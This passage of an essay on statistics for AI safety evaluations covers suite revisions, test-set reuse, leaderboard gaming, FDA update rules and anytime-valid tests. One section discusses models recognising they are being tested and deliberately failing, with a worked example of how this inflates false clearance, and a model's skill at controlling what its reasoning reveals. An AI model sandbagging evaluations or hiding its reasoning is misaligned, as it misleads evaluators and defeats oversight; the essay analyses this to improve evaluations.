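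None of this protects a rule based on an average. If a model solves 10 of 100 tasks, it scores 10%. Adding 100 tasks that it can't do lowers its score to 5%, although the model is as capable as before. Under such a rule, extending the suite can produce a false clearance as easily as shrinking it can.

Actual decisions rarely follow such a mechanical rule. Anthropic, for example, makes a judgement based on automated tests, expert trials and its staff's experience of using the model. This lets it allow for a test's known faults. But nobody can calculate the false clearance rate of such a judgement, because it follows no fixed rule. A trial team with no stopping rule has no defined error rate for the same reason.

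### How suites changed in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators have good reasons to change their suites, since models improve until old tasks are too easy and closer inspection turns up errors. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* described a set of 228 tasks, up from 170. METR had added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. METR also moved to different test software.

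| Model | Old time horizon, minutes (interval) | New time horizon, minutes (interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Measured horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepts this change in what it measures in order to have a better suite.

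If the danger threshold were three hours (180 minutes), GPT-5's point estimate would have been below it on the old suite and above it on the new one. A test designed to limit false clearance would have used the upper end of the interval instead. That was 281 minutes on the old suite and 480 on the new, so the model would not have been cleared on either suite. The wide interval already reflected how much the estimate depended on the choice of tasks.

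METR changed the suite again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. A suite of only computer-checkable tasks would have missed both weaknesses. Adding such tasks to an average would lower the models' scores even if they could do the original tasks as well as before.

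Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, has changed even more. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 3,000 questions. Scale AI, which helped create it, describes a later version with 2,500, after the exam's makers removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search and replaced some from a reserve pool. *HLE-Verified* (2026) then corrected 1,143 questions or answers and set aside 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher where the original question or answer had been wrong. A refined version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. It is now part of the main index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which lists the original exam as a legacy test.

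The exam doesn't measure danger, but the same kind of error in a safety test would make a model more likely to be cleared. If a task is impossible because of a mistake, every model fails it and looks safer. When Anthropic used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which a model rebuilds a program, it excluded 34 because the original programs didn't reliably pass the tasks' own checks. If a 100-task danger test had the same share of impossible tasks, only 83 would be informative. A model that failed them all could have a success rate of 3.5% on the working tasks, compared with 3.0% if all 100 tasks worked.

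Developers also retire tests that have become too easy. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a perfect score on the 35 hacking challenges Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already solved them all, and Anthropic no longer considered the set informative enough about the strongest models. By September, Anthropic had also stopped running its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

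Retiring such tests makes sense for comparing models, because a test that every model passes can't separate them. For clearance, however, a low score on a test of AI research would have been evidence that a model couldn't replace researchers. A very high score provides no such reassurance, and dropping the test doesn't restore it. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's judgement that Mythos 5.1 is not close to replacing them, and on internal measures of how fast its research is moving. It acknowledges that losing its most concrete tests is one reason it is less confident than before that this risk is low.

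A harder case is a test whose result the developer discounts. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range Anthropic associates with the higher of its risk tiers for manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Both reasons may be right, but discounting the result for them would preserve the error rate only if the company had settled on them before it saw the score. Anthropic handled another doubtful test better. It says it intends to drop a test on evading DNA screening from future reports, but it still reported the result for Mythos 5.1 and announced the decision before publishing results for any later model.

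### Where the analogy fails

Trials assign patients to treatments at random, so only chance and the treatment can make the groups differ. Most safety evaluations have no control group and compare one model with a fixed threshold, so the result also depends on the instructions, tools and time that the model gets. When METR ran the same tasks in its old and new test software, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Evaluators can measure such effects well by running every task in both setups, as METR did, but they can't test the better tools that users may build after release. A confidence limit therefore applies only to the tested setup, and the model might exceed it in another.

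The choice of tasks causes a deeper problem. Patients in a trial are volunteers from certain hospitals, not a random sample, but random assignment still gives a valid comparison among them. A test against a fixed threshold has no random assignment, so its error rate is meaningful only if the tasks represent some larger population. Nobody has a list of all the ways to misuse a model from which to draw a sample. METR says that it updated its suite without rigid selection criteria, and that the work showed how important it is to define the tasks it wants to measure. Even 3,000 independent failures provide little evidence about a kind of attack that the suite's designers never thought of. Reusing the questions for later models weakens the guarantee further.

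Finally, unlike a drug, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect such recognition in Claude Mythos 5.2 from the model's internal activity. In 43% of the behavioural audits, the signs of test awareness were strong enough for the reviewing system to link them to one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

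A model that deliberately fails tests it recognises could be cleared much more often. Suppose a model can solve 5% of hacking tasks, but recognises 43% of them as tests and deliberately fails those. The 43% figure comes from audits of behaviour, not hacking tests, so this is only an illustration. The model's observed success rate would be 2.85%, and its chance of failing all 59 tasks would rise from 4.8% to 18%. A longer test would not solve the problem, because it would only estimate the 2.85% rate more precisely.

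Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

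## Reusing test questions while the model and the tests change

A trial tests one fixed treatment. If the blood pressure drug fails, researchers can't change the molecule and retest it on the same patients as if the first test had never happened. AI developers do something similar when they test a model, change it because of the result, and give the new version the same questions. Scores can then rise even if the model hasn't improved, because the developer has adapted it to those questions. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting to the test set.

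### The best of several equal versions

Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, and each would answer 50% of all possible yes-or-no questions on some subject correctly. The developer tests them on 400 independent questions and keeps the version with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The largest of ten independent standard normal values averages 1.54, so the highest score averages 50% + 1.54 × 2.5%, or 53.8%, although the chosen version would average 50% on new questions.

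| Versions tried | Average best score, independent versions | Average best score, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 53.1% |

Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores differ less by chance. If their scores have correlation ρ, the bias from keeping the highest score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which halves it when ρ = 0.75. If the questions measured a dangerous ability and the developer kept the lowest score, the bias would lower the score by the same amount and make the model look safer.

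*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a stronger way to exploit the scores than picking a winner, and it requires no knowledge of the subject. Someone submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. With 100 submissions on the 400 questions, the sets kept are right about 52% of the time, and a majority vote of about 50 such sets is right about 61% of the time. On new questions, the same method would be right only about 50% of the time. The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions.

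### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both tricks work because the test returns an exact score every time. Computer scientists have therefore designed rules that reveal less.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use the usual split between a training set, which the analyst may study freely, and a holdout set, which is kept for testing. In their experiment, each set had 10,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could truly exceed 50% accuracy. The analyst built a model from 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets. The model scored over 63% on the holdout set because that set had helped to select its attributes.

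Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a model's accuracy, it does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it reports the training average.
3. Otherwise it reports the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget B.
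4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst who isn't overfitting therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout set. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any answer can depend on a single example. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of questions that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points prevented the overfitting.

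The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own remedy, is designed for competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and a leaderboard shows their best result. It works with the error rate, so lower is better:

1. It computes the new submission's error rate on the test set.
2. If this beats the previous best by more than a step η, it publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

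The error rate can't fall below zero, so only about 1/η submissions can change the leaderboard, and the entrant learns little from the rest. For k submissions and n questions, the published best stays within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, however the entrant uses the feedback. No method can do better than a constant times √(log(k)/n). The guarantee doesn't cover submissions that fail to improve on the best, because the Ladder gives no estimate for them.

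These guarantees need very large test sets. The table uses the published bounds with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, and a budget of ten for Thresholdout. In the first row, every submission gets its own new questions.

| Method | Questions for 100 submissions | Questions for 10,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| New questions every time | 166,000 | 26 million |
| Ladder | 280,000 | 410,000 |
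| Thresholdout | 55 million | 84 million |

The bounds cover the worst case, and Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. Even so, a suite of a few hundred tasks is far too small for either proof to help. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder itself can overfit severely when the sample is small.

A version of the Ladder without a fixed step publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds its estimated standard error. Blum and Hardt used it to replay 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and obtained nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows only that the rule does not harm honest entrants. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from a separate simulation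 of the majority-vote attack, in which the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased while the Ladder's bias stayed small.

### Why public benchmarks overfitted less than expected

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then retested models from a decade of research.

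| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy on new images | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Best original model | 98.4% → 95.5% | 82.9% → 72.2% |
| Gain on new images per point gained on old ones | 1.69 points | 1.11 points |

The last row suggests that something other than overfitting caused the drops. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, newer models would have benefited more from this and would have lost more accuracy on new images. They lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. An earlier replication by the same team, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), found the same pattern. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate images. The comparison shows that a decade of progress was real,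 though it can't exclude overfitting that inflated every model's score equally.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs et al. (2019) compared public and final rankings in 120 Kaggle competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Kaggle computes its final ranking on data that entrants never receive scores for. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and final scores generally move together, though the gaps are large in some competitions.

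One explanation is that entrants in effect follow the Ladder rule themselves when they use the leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best. A large test set also leaves less room for lucky gains. The original ImageNet test used 50,000 images, so for a model that is right 80% of the time, the best of 1,000 equal and independent versions would gain only about 0.6 percentage points by luck. With 400 questions, it would gain about 6.5 points. The reassuring results therefore provide little evidence about safety suites with a few dozen or a few hundred tasks.

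### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that some companies could test many private variants and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images.

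To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Some of the second gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since choosing the best-scoring variant can select for quality as well as luck. The paper's simulations leave unclear how much a company gains from submitting more variants, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

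Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. It also said that any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows. The first point is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the highest of several noisy scores biases its published score upward. The intervals imply a standard error of about 10 points per score, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. That is more than the score gap between the two copies, which ranked four places apart.

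Votes can also become training material. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team recommends that Arena cap the number of variants each company can test at once and permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, so that readers can see when a top score was the best of 27.

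### Bio-creep in medical software

Medical software has the same problem as other AI, but its regulators already think in terms of error rates. The FDA traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers describe changes in advance and then make them without further review. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked what rule should determine whether each update goes live.

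They judged each version on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if, compared with its predecessor, it was at most 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. Suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the next does the reverse. Each update is acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. Repeated often enough, this produces bio-creep, a gradual decline through individually approved updates. Bio-creep can happen even when every test uses new patients.

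The study compared six policies:

- Fixed keeps the first version for ever.
- Blind approves every update.
- Baseline tests each update against the first version, at the 5% level.
- Reset tests each update against the latest approved version, at the 5% level.
- BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier.
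- BABR limits a ratio instead, dividing the expected number of bad approvals by one plus the expected number of proven improvements.

BAC combines several methods from clinical trials. As new patients' results arrive, it evaluates each proposed update in a separate group sequential test with a Pocock-type spending function. The update must prove acceptable against every approved version, in a fixed sequence that starts with the oldest. The alpha for each test comes out of the total of 0.2 and becomes available again once the test has left the window. BABR works similarly but releases extra alpha when an update proves better than the previous benchmark.

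The table shows results from three of the simulations. Bad approvals are the highest average number in any window.

| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Alternating quality: bad approvals | Alternating quality: final sensitivity | Rapid improvement: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | – | – | 15.0 | 71.1% | 79.0% |
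| Baseline | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Reset allowed sensitivity to fall by about 7 points when the manufacturer kept proposing slightly worse versions. Baseline prevented that but failed when quality rose and fell, because it could replace a much-improved version with any later one that still matched the original. BAC and BABR avoided both problems. When every update was a large improvement, they were slower to approve it, which lowered average sensitivity by 1 to 2 points compared with Reset. Each simulation had only 50 runs, so a zero in the table doesn't mean the true rate is zero.

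AI developers could make the same mistake as Reset if they cleared each model because it was not much more dangerous than the last one. They can avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed threshold.

The policies assume that the patients stay broadly the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes this assumption as a limit of the earlier error control. In a simulation where changes over time kept altering which version was better, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the unchanged original. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest a possible solution in which experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

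### Testing updates on the same patients

BAC needs new patients for every test, and good medical test data are expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for testing a series of a manufacturer's updates on one dataset. The manufacturer learns only whether each update passed.

Because the feedback is so limited, the possible updates can be counted. The second update can depend on one answer, so there are two possible second updates, then four possible third ones, and so on. Fifteen rounds give 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible updates. Dividing alpha among all of them controls the familywise error rate whatever the manufacturer does, but with a total alpha of 0.1, each test gets only 0.000003.

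Feng and colleagues recover much of the lost power by treating these possibilities as a graph that passes alpha on after each success. In their experiments, an approved update passes 80% of its alpha to the next test, 80% of the remainder to the one after, and so on until the next approval. Two refinements rely on successive updates making similar errors. The first relaxes the thresholds within a run of failures, based on the correlation between the updates. In the second, the manufacturer specifies in advance exactly how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. The more closely its real updates resemble these hypothetical ones, the less extra alpha they need.

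The researchers simulated a manufacturer that started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. It tried 50 changes on the same 100 patients, testing each at the 10% significance level without correction, and built on whichever passed. In 75% of simulations it approved at least one inferior update. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. The manufacturer concluded that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. All the corrected methods kept the chance of approving an inferior update at or below 10%.

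In a second simulation most updates were real improvements, and the manufacturer tested up to 15 of them on 800 patients:

| Method | Average updates approved |
|---|---|
| Alpha divided among all possibilities | 2 |
| Alpha passed on after approvals | 4.5 |
| Also using correlation between updates | 5 |
| Also using the hypothetical updates | 5.5 |

The final AUC was 0.80 with the last method and 0.75 with the first. The methods ranked in the same order but differed less when the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure from intensive-care records.

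The counting argument gives a simpler answer for a safety test in which a developer revises a model until it passes. A fifth attempt can follow only one history, four failures, so five attempts involve five possible models instead of 31. The developer can test each at 1% and keep the total chance of false clearance below 5%, even on the same tasks. If the danger threshold is a 5% success rate and a model must fail every task to be cleared, each test needs 90 tasks, compared with 59 for a single attempt. The longer test also stops more safe models. A model with a true success rate of 1% is stopped 60% of the time, compared with 45% on the 59-task test.

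This works only if the people revising the model learn only that it failed. They usually want to know which tasks the model solved and how, and a developer that runs its own tests can read every transcript. The developer could use one set of tasks for diagnosis and have a separate team keep a second set hidden for the decision.

### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA's 2019 proposal has since developed into predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits a plan with its application to market an AI device, and the FDA reviews both together. After approval, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray (2024) describe the first final guidance, from December 2024. The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

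Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. For example, the maker of software that detects blocked arteries in brain scans might plan to retrain it on more images. The maker would state beforehand how it will test the retrained version and what result would allow release. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and quality systems and explains when a change still requires a new submission.

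Like an adaptive trial's protocol, these plans commit the manufacturer to a rule before it sees how an update performs. A plan's protection against errors depends on which comparisons it requires and whether it limits the error rate across the whole series of updates. A manufacturer could write Reset into its plan, follow it exactly and still get bio-creep. The guidance isn't legally binding, as Knobbe Martens points out, which leaves much to the FDA's review of each plan.

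## Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Change control plans and stopping boundaries work only if someone has foreseen how the testing will go. A spending function lets a committee choose when to look at the data, but the trial still needs a planned total amount of data. AI evaluators may not have one, because they add tasks when a result is unclear or when someone thinks of a new attack. An anytime-valid test needs no schedule of looks and keeps its error guarantee whenever the analyst stops. Many of these tests use e-values, which are easiest to understand as the wealth of someone betting against the null hypothesis.

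### A bet against the null hypothesis

Suppose a developer will clear a model only if it succeeds at fewer than 20% of a class of hacking tasks. The null hypothesis is that its success rate is at least 20%. A bettor who doubts this starts with 1 unit of money and stakes part of it on every task. Each failed task multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.125, and each success multiplies it by 0.5. If the true success rate is p, the average multiplier is

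1.125(1 − p) + 0.5p = 1.125 − 0.625p

At p = 20% this is 1, so the bet is fair. At any higher rate it is below 1, for example 0.94 at 30%, so the bettor loses money on average. The bettor therefore can't expect a profit at any rate the null hypothesis allows. This makes the wealth an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

With an alpha of 5%, the evaluators clear the model when wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Twenty-five straight failures bring wealth to 1.125²⁵ = 19.0, so clearing the model takes 26. A fixed-sample test needs only 14, since a model with a 20% success rate fails 14 tasks in a row 4.4% of the time.

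| Successes so far | Tasks needed, betting | Tasks needed, fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 14 |
| 1 | 33 | 22 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 47 | 37 |

The betting column describes a single test, and evaluators can move down it as successes occur. The fixed column describes four separate tests, and moving from one to the next after each failure would give a model with a 20% success rate a 9.8% chance of clearance by the fourth row.

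### Why wealth rarely reaches 20

The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the bettor stops as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, or after N tasks if that never happens.
2. No single bet has a positive expected profit, whatever the earlier results, so stopping early can't create one. The expected final wealth is at most the starting amount, 1.
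3. Wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever the bettor reached the target. The expected final wealth is therefore at least (1/α) × Pr(reaching the target within N tasks).
4. Together these give Pr(reaching the target within N tasks) ≤ α. This is true for every N, however large, so it is also true with no limit on the number of tasks.

Stopping for another reason, such as a deadline or loss of interest, can only make evaluators miss a later crossing. The proof uses no normal approximation, so the result holds exactly even for a few dozen tasks.

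In the hacking example the bound is nearly exact. Wealth grows by at most an eighth at a time, so when it first reaches 20 or more it is still below 22.5. If testing could continue forever, a model with a 20% success rate would therefore have a chance of clearance between 1/22.5 = 4.4% and 5%. The chance is lower when testing ends sooner, and leaving part of alpha unused is one drawback of the method.

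### Choosing how much to bet

Each multiplier is the probability of the outcome at a 10% success rate divided by its probability at 20%: 0.9/0.8 for a failure and 0.1/0.2 for a success. The bettor's wealth is therefore the likelihood ratio that Wald's factory inspectors used, and these stakes make it grow fastest if the true rate is 10%. The number of tasks needed for clearance is roughly

ln 20/[(1 − p) ln 1.125 + p ln 0.5]

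This gives about 40 tasks for a model with a true rate of 5% and about 80 for one at 10%. At 15% the denominator is slightly negative, so the bettor tends to lose money even though the model is below the threshold. Smaller stakes, with multipliers of 1.0625 and 0.75, would work better for that model, but clearing it would take about 360 tasks.

The bettor could also stake everything, so that a failure multiplies wealth by 1.25 and a success reduces it to zero. This strategy would clear the model after 14 straight failures, just like the fixed test, but if the model succeeded even once, no number of later failures could clear it.

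The bettor can change the stake during the test, for example by staking less on the next task after two early successes. The proof requires only that each bet be fair, or worse than fair, given everything known when the bettor places it.

### What must still be fixed

The evaluators have to state the null hypothesis before testing, including the threshold, the model and the kind of task. A failure can multiply wealth by at most 1.25 with a threshold of 20%, or 1.43 with a threshold of 30%. Raising the threshold after a run of failures would therefore credit the bettor with more wealth than they could have won at the time.

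The evaluators must also fix the scoring rule, and the bettor must choose each stake before seeing the outcome. If the evaluators discarded a task as faulty whenever the model succeeded at it, the bettor's wealth would never fall, and any model that sometimes fails would eventually pass. A model with a 20% success rate would reach 26 counted failures after about 33 tasks.

Two bettors with different strategies can start with half a unit each and add up their wealth. The total is still an e-value, and it grows nearly as fast as the better strategy's wealth. If each started with a full unit and they reported only the larger result, the error rate could double.

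The guarantee can fail when tasks are related. Suppose tasks come in families of ten, and the model can solve every task in 20% of families and none in the rest. Its success rate is 20%, but once it fails one task in a family, it is certain to fail the other nine. A failed family multiplies wealth by 1.125¹⁰ ≈ 3.25, so three failed families in a row are more than enough for clearance. The first three families all fail 51% of the time. Betting once per family, on the family's average score, restores the guarantee. Each bet then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.625 × (0.2 − average score), so clearance takes at least 26 families.

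In return for these restrictions, evaluators can continue after an encouraging result without a penalty. If one laboratory ends with wealth of 8 and a second then tests the same null hypothesis on new tasks and reaches 3, the combined e-value is their product, 24. This is valid even if the second laboratory ran its test only because the first result looked promising. Multiplying ordinary p-values in this way would not control the error rate.

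### The cost in power

Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, compared this kind of test with a group sequential design. Their simulated trials had up to 200 patients per arm and 20 equally spaced looks, with response rates of 30% on the control treatment and 45% on the new one. The bettor took patients in pairs, one from each arm. Wealth was multiplied by 1.31 if only the treated patient responded and by 0.69 if only the control patient did. When the treatment has no effect, these two outcomes are equally likely whatever the common response rate, so the bet is fair. With a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, the trial succeeded if wealth reached 40.

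| Method | False positives | Power | Average patients per arm if the treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming type | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| E-value | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| Bayesian, adjusted threshold | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |
| Uncorrected p-values | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |

The O'Brien–Fleming method succeeded where the e-value failed in 14.1% of the trials of a working treatment, and the reverse happened in 0.2%. The gap was wider for small effects. With five looks and a true difference of 10 percentage points, power was 26% for the e-value and 55% for the group sequential test. With a difference of 20 points, both tests had power above 90% at this control rate. A badly chosen stake reduced power even more, from 72% to 12% in the main example when the stake was cut from 31% of wealth to 10%.

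Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the advantage reverses if researchers look after every pair of patients. The e-value's power was then 75%, while the O'Brien–Fleming design's fell to 10%. This result is almost certainly an artefact. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary was supposed to hold the error rate at 2.5%, but the rate was 4.3%. The 4.3% error rate and 10% power match the chance that the first two treated patients respond and the first two control patients don't, which is 4.4% with no effect and 9.9% with the assumed one. In that case the estimated standard error is zero and z is infinite, so no boundary can prevent a rejection. Raising the cut-offs to compensate would leave almost no other way to reject the null hypothesis. The reported average of 180 patients per arm also fits this explanation, since trials would average 180 if 10% stopped after two patients per arm and the rest ran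 to 200.

An O'Brien–Fleming design loses very little power when the data are monitored continuously. For a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, its final cut-off is then 2.24, compared with 1.96 for a single test. In the simulated trial, a normal approximation gives a power of about 86% with continuous monitoring.

In *YEAST*, Kurennoy, Dodin and colleagues (2024) tried such a continuous boundary on orders from an online shop. They randomly divided the customers into two groups 100,000 times, lowered one group's order values by 20%, and monitored the difference in revenue at a 5% error rate. Their test detected the drop 68% of the time, while seven versions of two anytime-valid tests detected it between 7% and 23% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the new test, because monitoring continued past the number of orders the test was designed for. When monitoring stopped at that number, the new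 test detected the drop 45% of the time, about twice the best anytime-valid result.

In the shop data, when Kurennoy and colleagues treated repeat orders from the same customer as independent, their test's false positive rate rose from 4.4% to 16.8%.

Evaluators who know the maximum number of tasks they might run should therefore usually prefer a group sequential test, even if they want to check the results after every task. E-values are worth using when nobody can set that maximum, or when later tests may depend on earlier results in unpredictable ways.

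### Searching for a model's weak spots

Many AI evaluators don't test a fixed list of questions. They try a few, notice where the model struggles, and try more of the same kind. An ordinary test can't turn such results into an average score, because the questions are deliberately unrepresentative. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, therefore test two other hypotheses:

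- **The model's null** is that the model scores at least some threshold, such as 85%, on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the population. Rejecting it means the audit has found a weak spot.
- **The auditor's null** is that the auditor's search will have settled on a weak spot by a set number of questions. Rejecting it means the model has passed this audit.

The auditor bets against the null hypothesis that the model's accuracy is at least 85% in every group, and uses the results so far to choose which group to sample, how much to stake and when to stop. If the auditor guesses that accuracy in some group is 65% instead of 85%, a wrong answer multiplies wealth by 0.35/0.15 = 2.33 and a right one by 0.65/0.85 = 0.76, so four wrong answers in a row are enough to reject the null at the 5% level. If every group meets the threshold, no choice of groups can make the auditor's wealth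 grow on average.

The researchers first simulated a model that was weak at chemistry answering 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset. An automated auditor used each answer to decide where to look next, and it found the weakness much more often than auditors that followed a preset plan. An auditor told where the weakness was needed as few as 15 to 25 questions.

They then audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor concentrated on the weaker categories without prior information about which they were.

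The protection is weaker for a developer who wants to clear a model. The test limits false alarms, which are wrong rejections of the model's null, to 5% however the auditor searches. Rejecting the auditor's null shows only that this auditor did not find a lasting weakness, so a poor search can falsely clear a model without any statistical error in the test. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed plan often passed models that had a lasting weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become opposites as the question budget grows, but only for an auditor certain to find any weak spot eventually. They also prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can have power above alpha before the set number of questions, so a strong early run can't shorten the audit.

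### Estimating a score from fewer questions

Other evaluators want an average score but can't pay experts to mark every answer. An anytime-valid confidence interval lets them stop marking as soon as the estimate is precise enough. For each possible average score, a separate bettor bets that it is wrong, and the interval contains every value whose bettor has not yet multiplied their starting money by 1/α.

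*CELEUS* (2026) applies this to a fixed pool of questions. A smaller model predicts how the tested model will do on each question, and the method uses these predictions for questions that haven't been marked. It chooses questions to mark where the prediction is most likely to be wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, it divides each prediction error by the question's probability of selection, so an error on a question that was twice as likely to be selected counts half as much.

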